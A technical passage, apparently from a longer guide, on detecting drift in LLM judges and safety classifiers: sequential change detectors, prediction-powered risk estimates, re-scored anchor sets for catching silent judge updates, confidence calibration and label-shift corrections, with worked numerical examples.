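Averaging the error rate since launch makes the monitor slow to react to later changes. Suppose a judge works well for a year and its error rate then jumps by 20 points. The average takes more than 17 weeks to rise by 5 points, even with unlimited labels. If the error rate instead rises by half a point a week from launch, the average passes the 5-point limit after about 19 weeks, when the current rate has risen by almost 10 points.

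As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any test detects a change. This gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms but still bounds how often they occur on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proposes another detector for harmful shifts, with a shorter delay for larger rises in loss.

WATCH, a system from Prinster and colleagues, tries to adapt to mild input shifts and raises an alarm when it can't. It runs two betting processes. One uses inputs alone to detect changes in the material, and the other uses labels to test how far the model's predictions are from the truth. When the first detects a shift, WATCH begins reweighting the labelled examples for the second, using the same ratio w(x) as Leong. Alarms from both processes suggest that the material has changed too much to adapt to.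 An alarm from the labelled process alone suggests that the relation between inputs and correct labels has changed, which for an overseer would be a standard change. A silent judge change could produce the same pattern, because it also moves predictions away from the labels while the inputs stay the same.

On medical-expenditure data with a harmless shift, an ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. On three datasets with harmful changes, WATCH took 116 to 190 steps on average to detect the change, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test took 537 to 803. The gap nearly disappeared on one dataset when both methods used versions that restart the test. These experiments used tabular data and small prediction models, not language models. WATCH also depends on accurate weight estimates, and Leong's results show how badly these can fail on embeddings from safety classifiers. WATCH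 should at least raise an alarm when the estimates fail, since it tests whether the weights are accurate as well as whether the labels have changed.

*WATCH* needed a correction after publication to add a condition missing from its guarantee: the next item may depend on which items came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues note that their main application satisfies the condition, so its results remain valid.

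A team with few human labels can stretch them by using a second model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let an auxiliary model label a large random sample and then correct its mistakes with a small human-labelled one:

risk = η × (model-estimated error on unlabelled items) + (true error on labelled items) − η × (model-estimated error on labelled items).

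If η = 1 and the auxiliary model estimates an error rate of 12% on the large sample, but 10% on the human-labelled items, where people find 14%, the corrected estimate is 12 + 14 − 10 = 16%. η controls how much the estimate relies on the auxiliary model, and the monitor can adjust η from past data. A poor auxiliary model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, because the human labels correct for the model's errors in every period. This correction requires the human-labelled items to be a random sample of current traffic, labelled under the current standard.

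Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model answering multiple-choice questions, with one human label and 15 model labels per step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error since the start exceeded the allowed level at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor using only human labels raised one at about step 530. The combined monitor therefore needed about 30 fewer human labels but used roughly 7,500 model labels. With GPT-4.1, a better auxiliary model, the alarm came earlier, at step 450 on average.

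Their default settings allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen all these delays. In a separate image test, a monitor that used no labels after launch failed to raise an alarm before the test ended.

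## Re-scoring a fixed set of human-labelled items

Suppose the share of Netflix's notes that pass the judge falls from 80% to 70% in a month. The scores alone can't show whether the writing model got worse or the judge became harsher. New human labels would show which happened, but they are scarce. Li's method needs human labels only once, before monitoring starts.

An anchor set is a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the current judge scores repeatedly. If the judge starts giving the same items lower scores, the judge has changed.

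### Li's anchor method

Li runs two monitors side by side. The main monitor follows the product. A cheap judge scores every item, a stronger judge scores a sample, and an e-process gathers evidence that quality has fallen on some criterion within some topic. The second monitor follows the stronger judge:

1. Before launch, choose k items, collect human scores for each of them on R criteria, and freeze both. Put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.
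2. At regular intervals, for example after every five live items, draw one anchor at random and have the current judge score it.
3. For each criterion, compute the rescaled gap between the judge's score y and the human score h: g = (y − h + 1) / 2. A gap of 0.5 means that they agree, and a higher one means that the judge is more generous.
4. Compare g with q, the average gap of the launch judge over the whole anchor set. The launch judge need not agree with people. If it was always 0.1 too generous, q is 0.55, and only a departure from 0.55 counts as change.
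5. For each criterion, run two of the betting games described earlier, each starting with one dollar. One bettor bets that the judge has become more lenient and multiplies the money by the e-value 1 + λ(g − q), where λ is the stake. The other bets that it has become harsher and uses 1 + λ(q − g).
6. Raise an alarm when any of the 2R bettors reaches 2R/α dollars.

If the judge has not changed, each bettor has at most an α/(2R) chance of ever reaching the threshold, so the chance of any false alarm is at most α. With five criteria and α = 0.1, the threshold is 100 dollars.

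A harsher judge also lowers the scores in the main monitor, which may raise its alarm first. Li therefore waits for a guard window of W more items before blaming the product. There are three possible verdicts:

- None: neither monitor has raised an alarm.
- Judge: the anchors raised an alarm before the main monitor did, or at most W items after it.
- System, meaning the product: the main monitor raised an alarm, and the anchors did not do so by the end of the guard window.

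An anchor's gap depends only on its text, its human score and the current judge, so a change in the product can't affect it. The text and human score are frozen. If Netflix replaced its writing model or filled its catalogue with stand-up specials, the anchors would still be the same notes from launch. So if only the product changes, the chance of wrongly blaming the judge is at most α, however long the guard window is.

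The opposite mistake has no such limit. A judge change affects both monitors, so the verdict depends on which alarm comes first and by how much.

The anchors also have to be scored with the same model name, prompt, parser and threshold as the live items. A separate test script with its own copy of the prompt would not reflect an edit to the live prompt.

### How long detection takes

Suppose a new version of the judge is more lenient by 0.07 on one criterion. The rescaling halves this, so the average gap rises by μ = 0.035. Assume that individual gaps have a standard deviation σ of 0.1, which is a guess for illustration and not a figure from Li. With a stake of 2, the largest allowed when q is 0.5, each anchor score adds on average about

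λμ − λ²(σ² + μ²) / 2 = 0.070 − 0.022 ≈ 0.0476

to the natural logarithm of the bettor's money. The logarithm of 100 is 4.61, so an alarm takes about 4.61 / 0.0476 ≈ 97 anchor scores. If the team re-scores one anchor for every five live items, that is some 485 live items.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the judge became more lenient by only 0.03, detecting the change would take about 420 anchor scores, or 2,100 live items, even with the best stake. But q is a fixed reference, so small monthly shifts add up until the bettors detect them.

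A fixed q also has to be accurate. In Li's experiments it was exact, because the judge's scores came from a saved file and an unchanged judge always gave the same scores. A live judge's scores vary from call to call. If this noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.05, one pass over 200 anchors leaves an error of about 0.0035 in q. Under the assumptions above, that error could cause the bettors to falsely signal a judge change after about 7,400 anchor scores. Scoring every anchor several times at launch reduces the error.

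### Results on two datasets

Li tested the method on about 1,500 items from each of two public datasets. HelpSteer2 contains answers from AI assistants with human scores on five criteria, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts with scores on four. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li assembled simulated streams of 1,200 items from the saved scores, with the change after item 300 and 60 streams for each condition.

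In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the original judge. Li calls this a silent version bump, though the new model was also smaller. It was more lenient on almost every criterion, by up to 0.07. In another test, the same model was given a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and choose the lower of two scores when in doubt. This lowered the average score by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR. The table gives results for 200 anchors, with one anchor re-scored for every five items.

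| Change to the judge | Result | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Gemini version | detected as a judge change | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| New Gemini version | median delay | 498 items | 555 items |
| Strict prompt | blamed on the judge, W = 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Strict prompt | blamed on the judge, W = 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Strict prompt | median delay | 370 items | 205 items |

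The 60 detections on HelpSteer2 probably include two alarms that came before the change. A separate comparison of detectors, which seems to count only alarms after the change, gives a detection rate of 97% (58 of 60).

No run with the new Gemini version produced a false alarm about the product. These runs were the easier test, because the new version is a lenient judge that raises scores, and the main monitor reacts only to falls. The strict prompt lowers scores, which pushes the main monitor towards a false alarm. All the errors in the strict-prompt runs were false alarms about the product, and a longer guard window removed most of them.

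Half of the 120 strict-prompt runs also contained a real decline in the product. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict in those runs too, reasoning that nobody can trust the main monitor once its judge has changed. A team that stopped investigating after that verdict would miss the decline, so it has to restore or re-baseline the judge and then check the product again.

When only the product got worse, the method wrongly attributed the decline to the judge in 2 of 60 runs on each dataset, well below the allowed 10%. It correctly attributed the decline to the product in 41 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 on TL;DR, and raised no alarm in the rest.

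The method failed when it had too few anchor scores. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 and compared the usual set-up with a smaller one, which had 50 anchors and re-scored one for every 20 items. The smaller set-up wrongly attributed the judge's change to the product in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on TL;DR, compared with 0 and 6 for the larger one. The main monitor raised its alarm roughly 300 items before the anchors did, which was too early for the 50-item guard window. A team with so few anchor scores might be better off with no anchors, because it would at least know that it couldn't tell whether the judge or the product had changed.

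That comparison changed both the number of anchors and the re-scoring rate, but the rate was probably what mattered. Each re-score uses one anchor, so a higher rate gathers evidence faster. The size of the set mostly affects how well it represents the material. With the set fixed at 200 anchors, raising the rate from one in 20 to one in 10 and then one in 5 cut the delay in detecting the strict prompt on HelpSteer2 from 830 items to 695 and then 430.

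### Other detectors and the cost

Li also ran two conventional detectors on the same anchor scores. The first, the rolling z-test mentioned earlier, had a false-alarm rate of 75% on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR.

The second was the Page-Hinkley test, with a threshold that Li set using 60 other unchanged streams. Its false-alarm rates were low, at 8% and 3%, but it detected the new Gemini version in only 8% of HelpSteer2 streams and 40% of TL;DR streams. The e-process detected it in 97% and 83%, with false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams. Page-Hinkley detected the larger shift from the strict prompt in 65% of HelpSteer2 streams and all TL;DR streams. A different tolerance might have improved its results, but finding one takes more unchanged streams, which the e-process does not need.

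At Li's prices, scoring 1,000 items with the strong judge costs $1.56. The full monitoring set-up costs about 64% of that, or $1.00. Of that 64%, the cheap judge accounts for 12.5 percentage points, the strong judge's sample for about 30 and the anchors for 20. A version costing 21% as much as the strong judge missed most declines in the product. These figures exclude the cost of human labels.

Anchors would make up a much smaller share of the traffic in a busy service, because detection depends on the number of anchor scores rather than their share. If Netflix judged 200,000 notes a week and re-scored one anchor for every 200 notes, it would collect about 143 anchor scores a day, more than the 97 in the worked example. It would then need a longer guard window or a slower main monitor. Otherwise, the main monitor would again raise its alarm long before the anchor monitor did.

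### Re-scoring on a schedule

A team can also re-score the whole anchor set at fixed intervals, such as monthly. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested this on 977 Brazilian exam essays with human scores from 0 to 1,000. Within each of five pairs of older and newer judges, the average scores differed by 19 to 133 points. When both judges scored the same 20 essays, a paired t-test had at least an 86% chance of detecting the difference in four of the five pairs. Detecting the smallest difference, between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, required about 100 essays.

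Using the same essays each time removes the variation in quality between essays, which would otherwise hide a small shift. The amount each essay's score changes still varies, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points depending on the pair. If the standard deviation is 100 points, the average change has a standard error of 22 points over 20 essays and 10 points over 100. A team that repeats the t-test every month has to correct for repeated testing.

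A monitor that tracks correlation with human scores could miss a judge that has become much harsher, because correlation ignores a constant offset. All 12 judges in Sunkavalli's study had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, although their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Kappa can detect some of these shifts, but less efficiently. With 20 essays, a monitor based on weighted kappa had a 77% chance of detecting the largest shift, the 133-point drop from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, and could not show whether the new judge was harsher or more lenient.

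Anchors can also keep a chart continuous across a known update. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its average fall by 133 points even if its pupils wrote as well as before. Sunkavalli subtracted each version's average gap from the human scores on 100 essays, which reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average, though any one correction would typically be off by about 7 points. The method corrects averages, so individual essays can still have very wrong scores.

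### Changes that an average hides

Li's bettors react to the average gap, so they can miss a judge whose errors cancel out. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the previous judge on HelpSteer2, the average correctness score moved by only 0.008, but 30% of individual scores changed.

The problem is worse for a safety classifier, because opposite errors cancel out in the average of y − h, the classifier's label minus the human label. Suppose an update makes the classifier miss ten more of 100 harmful anchors and flag ten more of 100 harmless ones. With 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "allowed", each new miss lowers y − h by 1 for that item, and each new false flag raises it by 1. The average gap stays the same, but accuracy falls by ten percentage points.

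A team can avoid this by running separate bettors for harmful and harmless anchors, which amounts to monitoring recall and the false-positive rate. With α = 0.1, this raises the threshold from 20 to 40 dollars, so an alarm takes about a quarter more evidence.

It also helps to count flips, the anchors whose output changes between two versions, because the human label shows which version was right. The count still needs a baseline, which is the number of flips between two runs of the same version.

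An average over all topics can also dilute a change that affects only one. Suppose the judge becomes more lenient by 0.07 on one of six equally common topics. Under the earlier assumptions, bettors who pool all the topics need about 2,700 anchor scores to detect the change. Separate bettors for each topic need only about 810, even though their threshold is higher, at 600 dollars. Li pooled the topics because a judge change probably affects all of them, and separate bettors would be slower to detect such a change. A team could run both kinds on the same scores with a threshold of 700 dollars, which would raise the number of scores needed in the worked example from 97 to about 138.

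### Choosing the anchors

Zhang and Yang built their anchor set to show what kind of change an update has made. It contains 12 clearly sound research proposals, 12 clearly flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. Before a new judge goes into use, both versions score the set, which takes about 200 calls. The team then checks three things in order:

1. If more than half of the scores have the same value, or the sound and flawed proposals are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart, the new judge has stopped discriminating and the team should not use it.
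2. If the ranking differs more between versions than between two runs of either version, the team should re-score its old items or keep the old judge.
3. If more than 10% of proposals have crossed the decision boundary, the team should recalibrate the scores.

The first check needs both of its parts, the separation and the concentration of scores on one value. The failed Mistral judge described earlier had a separation of 0.24, just below the limit, and when Zhang and Yang redrew the anchors at random, its separation fell below the limit in only 51% of draws. However, its scores were clearly concentrated on one value. Zhang and Yang set these cut-offs after seeing some of the results, but then applied them unchanged to two later pairs of commercial models and reached sensible diagnoses. They put the minimum at about 24 anchors with a similar mix of quality.

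The size of a shift on the anchors is a poor estimate of its size on live material. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on ordinary proposals. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the shift was smaller on the anchors (0.45) than on ordinary proposals (0.73). A team that relied on the anchors would have expected 12.5% of verdicts to change, but 33% changed on ordinary proposals.

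Anchors should also come from the task the judge performs. Code-review anchors would not have revealed the Mistral failure, which affected only the scores for proposals.

Within a task, the anchors should cover easy, hard and borderline items. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) picked small sets of benchmark questions to predict language models' performance on the full benchmarks. Sets that covered the whole range of questions predicted performance much better than sets of the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones. The study tested models that answer questions, not judges, but a judge's anchors also stand in for a larger body of material.

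### Leaks into training and prompt tuning

An anchor set stops being a fair test if the judge has already learned its labels. Zhang and Yang drew their frozen proposals from public conference submissions and asked judges to name the source papers. The newer Qwen version correctly named 29%, and the older one 12%. A model can sometimes work out a title from the content, so this doesn't prove that the papers were in the newer version's training data. But a judge that had memorised the published reviews could agree better with the anchors' labels without judging new proposals any better.

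Exam boards have long dealt with this problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that secure testing programmes publish their specifications and evidence of validity but withhold the questions and answer keys. A team can keep its anchors private in the same way, although a judge's provider still receives the text at every re-score. The team should never include the human scores in the request, and should check whether the provider trains on customer data.

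Leaks can also happen inside the team. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "golden set" of posts labelled by the company's own policy specialists. Engineers edit a prompt and test it on the set until it reaches a target, and Pinterest later uses the same set to check for drift. After many rounds, the prompt may suit those posts better than live ones, so the baseline for later checks would overstate its accuracy on live posts. Reserving some labelled posts for drift checks would avoid this.

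A Meta engineering post on a system that classifies data for privacy rules explains why the separation matters. One attempt to optimise the system appeared to succeed when engineers scored it against the same model's earlier labels. When they re-scored it on a frozen set with human-reviewed labels, they found that the apparent gains were drift away from the policy's intent.

### How anchors age

Live material changes while the anchors stay the same. In the earlier example of investment scams, the classifier's recall on an anchor set from before the scams would still be 90%, although its live recall had fallen to 64%. The anchor result would correctly show that the classifier had not changed, but a team that treated it as a measure of live accuracy would be seriously misled.

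Re-scoring anchors against their original labels can't reveal a change in the standard either. It may even trigger a false alarm when the team correctly updates the judge's prompt to match a new policy.

Anchors can also become too easy. If every new judge gets them all right, they can no longer show an improvement, or a loss that affects only harder items. A test's stated difficulty can go out of date quickly. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) uses questions chosen so that models available in August 2026 would answer them correctly about 47% to 75% of the time. Seven weeks later, only 29 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard scored in that range, and the best scored 91.6%. The questions still separated strong models from weak ones, so the test remained useful. Judges may not improve at the same pace on moderation or note-writing.

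### Refreshing the set without losing the comparison

Pinterest adds posts to its golden set in numbered releases that never change afterwards. A model uses each candidate post's embedding to estimate how likely the post is to belong to the existing set, and the specialists label mostly the unlikely ones so that the set gains new kinds of posts. Pinterest tests the judge on the newest posts to see whether it handles new material, and re-tests the same judge and prompt on an old release to detect faults in the system.

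Tian and colleagues give no results from either check. The first check is also hard to interpret because Pinterest picks the new posts for being unusual, so a judge may do worse on them than on the older posts even if its accuracy on live traffic is steady.

When a policy changes, the specialists relabel the old posts under the new rules. Comparing the two sets of labels shows which verdicts the policy reversed, and the new labels become the standard for every judge. Human graders can also become stricter or more lenient over time, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out. A team could check for this by mixing in old posts that the new policy doesn't affect and seeing whether their labels change.

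Replacing the anchors breaks the comparison with earlier results unless the team scores both the old and new sets during the same period. Suppose a judge agrees with the human labels on 90% of the old anchors in June and 83% of the new ones in July. The judge could have become much worse, or the new set could just be harder. If the team also scored the new anchors in June and found 84% agreement, then agreement on the same items has fallen by only one point. The team has to run the June judge on the new anchors before the provider withdraws it.

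This correction assumes the new set is six points harder for every judge, which may not be true. Linking the two sets with several judges is safer. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links separate sets of benchmark questions by having the same models answer all of them, then adjusting the scales until the models' results match. Habba and colleagues instead keep the estimated difficulty of the old questions fixed while estimating the difficulty of the new ones. With 100 questions from each benchmark, they predicted full results to within two or three percentage points. But they needed results from dozens of models, and from about 100 for one collection of benchmarks, far more than most teams could run as judges.

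Replacing part of the set at a time is simpler. A team might replace a quarter of its anchors every three months and keep the other three quarters to link each release to the next.

With an e-process, the team also has to measure a launch gap for each new anchor, using the current judge. If that judge has already drifted a little, the new baseline includes that drift, and these undetected shifts can add up over several refreshes, as in bio-creep. To prevent this, the team can keep a permanent core of anchors with their original baseline and replace a core item only when its label is no longer correct.

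## Estimating accuracy when no labels arrive

Re-scoring an anchor set shows whether a judge has changed, but not how accurate it is on this week's material. Several methods try to estimate that accuracy from unlabelled traffic, usually using labels from launch as well. Each works only if some property of the traffic or the overseer has stayed the same.

### Why no method works in general

Suppose a classifier has the same error rates as the spam classifier in the earlier example, a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. With 10% harmful posts, it flags 13.5% of all posts. Some months later, it flags only 9.5%. At least three explanations fit:

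| Explanation | Prevalence | Recall | Precision | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Launch, for comparison) | 10% | 90% | 67% | 5.5% |
| The classifier misses more harm | 10% | 50% | 53% | 9.5% |
| Harmful posts have become rarer | 5.3% | 90% | 50% | 5.3% |
| Fewer posts of the kind it flags arrive | 7.4% | 86% | 67% | 4.2% |

The classifier misses 500 harmful posts in every 10,000 posts if recall has fallen, but only 53 if harmful posts have become rarer, compared with 100 at launch. The flag rate is the same in both cases, and precision differs by less than three percentage points, so even reviewers who label the flagged posts would take a long time to tell which has happened.

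The full set of scores may not help either. Suppose 47% of harmful posts are now of a new kind that the classifier scores exactly like harmless posts. Recall is then 0.53 × 0.90 + 0.47 × 0.05 ≈ 0.50, but the histogram of scores is the same as if prevalence had fallen to 5.3%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this problem is general. Without further assumptions about the classifier, a team that knows everything about the labelled launch data and the new inputs, but lacks the new labels, can work out the new accuracy only if this knowledge leaves just one possibility for P(y|x), the chance that y is the correct verdict for item x.

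The proof works by contradiction. Suppose two versions of P(y|x) both fit what the team knows but disagree about some of the items that arrive. A classifier could give each of these items a verdict that is less likely to be correct under the first version than under the second. Its error rate would be higher under the first version, but the team would have the same data in both cases. Any method must therefore return the same estimate for both versions, and that estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

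So no method works for every kind of shift, as the last two rows of the table show. In the third explanation, called label shift, prevalence changes, but harmful posts still look like the old harmful posts and harmless ones like the old harmless ones. In the fourth, called covariate shift, the mix of posts changes, but any given post is as likely to be harmful as before. A method that correctly returns 5.3% errors under label shift must be wrong under covariate shift, where the answer is 4.2%.

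A team therefore has to choose an assumption, and the choice also determines what it needs from the judge.

| Method | What must stay the same | What the judge must expose |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | the accuracy of verdicts at each level of confidence | a confidence for every verdict |
| Average thresholded confidence | the balance between confident errors and unconfident correct verdicts | a confidence that ranks verdicts |
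| Label-shift correction | recall and false-positive rate | verdicts only |
| Importance weighting | the correct verdict for each kind of item | verdicts only |
| Sparse joint shift | how items look, given their label and a few known features | verdicts only |

The last four also need labelled items from launch, and average confidence needs some to check or adjust the confidences.

### Estimates from confidence

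A classifier is calibrated if its confidence in a verdict matches the probability that the verdict is correct, so 80% of its verdicts with a confidence of 0.80 are correct. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy.

For example, a classifier might give four posts scores of 0.95, 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, where each score is the estimated chance that the post is harmful and anything above 0.5 is flagged. Its confidence in the four verdicts is 0.95, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, so its estimated accuracy is the average, 84%. The scores add up to 1.95 expected harmful posts, of which 1.65 are among the two flagged posts. The estimated recall is therefore 1.65 / 1.95 ≈ 85%, and the estimated precision is 1.65 / 2 ≈ 83%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) proposes calibrating each class separately, which reduces bias between the classes and makes such estimates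 possible for recall, precision and F1.

However, the classifier has to be calibrated on current traffic, and checking that takes current labels. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes a model trained on Telegram data from January and then left unchanged. By May its error rate had risen from 13% to 35%, but its average uncertainty (one minus confidence) had risen only from 21% to 24%. For a model trained on Reddit data from 2019, the error rate rose from 15% to 35% by 2023, while average uncertainty rose from 24% to 27%.

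One remedy, called difference of confidence, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the accuracy at launch. This cancels any constant overconfidence, but on the Telegram data it would have predicted that the error rate rose by 3 percentage points, when it actually rose by 21. Confidence can also stay high while accuracy collapses, as it did for the toxicity classifier on noisy embeddings described earlier. And if the standard changes, a classifier can remain confident in verdicts that have become wrong, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out.

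Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which doesn't require the confidence values to be accurate:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled items from launch, say 10%.
2. Find the confidence t such that 10% of those items fall below it.
3. Estimate the current error rate as the share of new items that fall below t.

If 16% of this week's posts fall below t, the estimated error rate is 16%. At launch, the number of correct verdicts below t equals the number of wrong verdicts above it. The estimate stays accurate as long as these two numbers remain equal.

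In most of Garg and colleagues' tests, this method had the smallest error. On Civil Comments, a dataset of news-site comments, its estimates were off by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 11 for both average confidence and difference of confidence. Its estimates were worse when new kinds of object appeared within familiar image categories, with errors of 7 to 20 points, though the other methods had even larger errors. New kinds of harm could similarly make estimates of a safety classifier's accuracy less reliable.

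Garg and colleagues tried two formulas for turning a model's probabilities into a confidence. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that with only two classes, nearly all common formulas give the same estimate because they rank the items in the same order. For a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5, the estimated error rate is the share of scores near the middle, between 0.28 and 0.72 if t is 0.72. A new scam that the classifier misses with a score of 0.02 therefore lowers the estimated error rate.

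### Whether an LLM judge's confidence is good enough

A team can get an LLM judge's confidence by reading the probability of the verdict token, if the service returns it, or by prompting the judge to output its confidence as a number.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared the two on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The main test used six older open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Hu measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence. An accuracy estimate based on average confidence can't be off by more than the ECE.

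| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, token probability | Token probability, harmful items | Token probability, harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.172 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.040 | 0.127 | 0.310 | 0.063 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.189 | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for all six models, but token probability was better at ranking likely errors below correct verdicts. The better signal therefore depends on the estimation method, because average confidence depends on calibration and thresholded confidence depends on ranking.

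The last two columns show a more serious problem. Llama 3.1 wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items, with high confidence. All six models were overconfident, and Hu found that rescaling each model's token probabilities with a single number cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. But that number suits a test set in which half the items are harmful, where Llama 3.1 was right 54% of the time. With the same error rates and 1% harmful items, it would be right only 16% of the time. Its rescaled confidence would probably still be near 54%, because it was about as confident on harmless items as on harmful ones.

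Models built as safety classifiers were better calibrated on average in Hu's tests, but they can also make errors with high confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard classified well but made many of its errors with confidence above 90%. According to *BingoGuard* (2025), Llama Guard 3 gave the token "unsafe" an average probability above 0.9 on harmful items at every level of severity, so its token probability is a poor indicator of how severe or borderline an item is.

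*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on judges that compare two answers. The study tested judges' stated confidence on RewardBench, a fairly easy set of comparisons, and JudgeBench, a harder one. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for the task, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 on RewardBench and 0.263 on JudgeBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that an overconfident judge looks well calibrated on easy material because it is usually right. A team that checked this judge on easy comparisons would trust its confidence, and would then badly overestimate its accuracy if the material became harder.

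They also trained a probe, a simple formula that uses the judge's internal activations to estimate how likely its verdict is to be correct. For the same judge, the probe's ECE was 0.190 on RewardBench and 0.135 on JudgeBench. It underestimated the judge's accuracy on easy material but was better calibrated on hard material. Training the probe requires labelled comparisons and access to the activations, which a provider's interface doesn't normally offer.

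A change of language can affect stated confidence and token probability differently. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions. The two signals were about equally well calibrated in English, but stated confidence was worse calibrated in African languages, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561 compared with 0.429 for token probability. Studies disagree about which signal is better in general, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can depend on how the signals are compared, even when the answers are the same.

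Stated confidence is often the only signal available to the team. For example, OpenAI's interface doesn't return token probabilities for gpt-5.4-mini, a reasoning model that Hu tested for reference. But stated confidence may hardly vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Stated confidence can also be constant in a judge that is well calibrated at launch. A judge that always states 80% and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its average confidence will stay at 80% however much its accuracy falls.

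### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Under label shift, a team needs only the judge's verdicts and its error rates from launch. Write F for the flag rate, r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and p for prevalence. The earlier formula for the flag rate is then F = r p + f (1 − p), and solving it for p gives

p = (F − f) / (r − f).

In the opening example, p = (0.095 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 5.3%. Precision is r p / F ≈ 50%, and the share of wrong verdicts is (1 − r) p + f (1 − p) ≈ 5.3%. For a judge with more than two possible verdicts, the team solves the same kind of equation with a confusion matrix, a table of how often items of each true class receive each verdict.

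Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to LLM judges and added a confidence interval. With m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless labelled items, and n unlabelled ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[F(1 − F)/n + p² r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀] / (r − f)².

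Suppose we estimate r and f from 200 harmful and 200 harmless posts, and n is very large. The 95% interval around 5.3% is then about ±3.4 percentage points, almost entirely because of uncertainty about f. Lee and colleagues derived a rule for dividing the labels between the two groups. Here it would assign about 350 of the 400 labels to harmless posts, which narrows the interval to ±2.6 points.

On votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction removed most of the bias from the estimated win rates of six models. The 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges examined on this data was accurate enough for the correction to beat the simpler method of labeling a random sample of the new items directly, with the same number of human labels. A judge that is equally accurate on both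 classes needs an accuracy above about 85% for the correction to do better. The correction is more attractive for monitoring, because the team can reuse its launch labels every week.

Some other corrections, such as the prediction-powered method described earlier, need human labels from current traffic. That method adds the average difference between human and model labels to the model's estimate. At launch the classifier flagged 13.5% of posts when 10% were harmful, a difference of −3.5 points. Adding that old difference to the new flag rate of 9.5% would give a prevalence of 6.0% instead of 5.3%.

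The label-shift correction fails if recall or the false-positive rate changes, and these are the changes a team watching for drift most wants to detect. If recall had fallen to 0.50, the formula would still return a prevalence of 5.3%, and the team would wrongly conclude that harm had nearly halved. The team could detect the failure from the formula only if it returned an impossible prevalence. For example, a flag rate of 4% would imply a prevalence of −1.2%, so the error rates must have changed unless sampling noise explains the result.

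Such changes are likely when the product or its users change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of judges that check for harmful answers depends on the type of attack, the kind of harm and the model that wrote the answer. On answers to direct requests, the same judge's accuracy ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on which model wrote them. Replacing the model that writes the answers can therefore invalidate a correction based on old error rates.

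### Reweighting old labels, and joint shifts

Importance weighting suits covariate shift. The team averages the errors on its old labelled items, weighted by the same w(x) that Leong used, so that types of item that have become more common count for more.

Suppose a Netflix judge was wrong on 30% of notes about stand-up specials and 8% of other notes. If stand-up made up 5% of the notes at launch, the overall error rate was 9.1%. If its share rises to 20%, each old stand-up note gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.05 = 4 and every other old note gets a weight of 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 0.84. The new estimated error rate is 0.20 × 30% + 0.80 × 8% = 12.4%.

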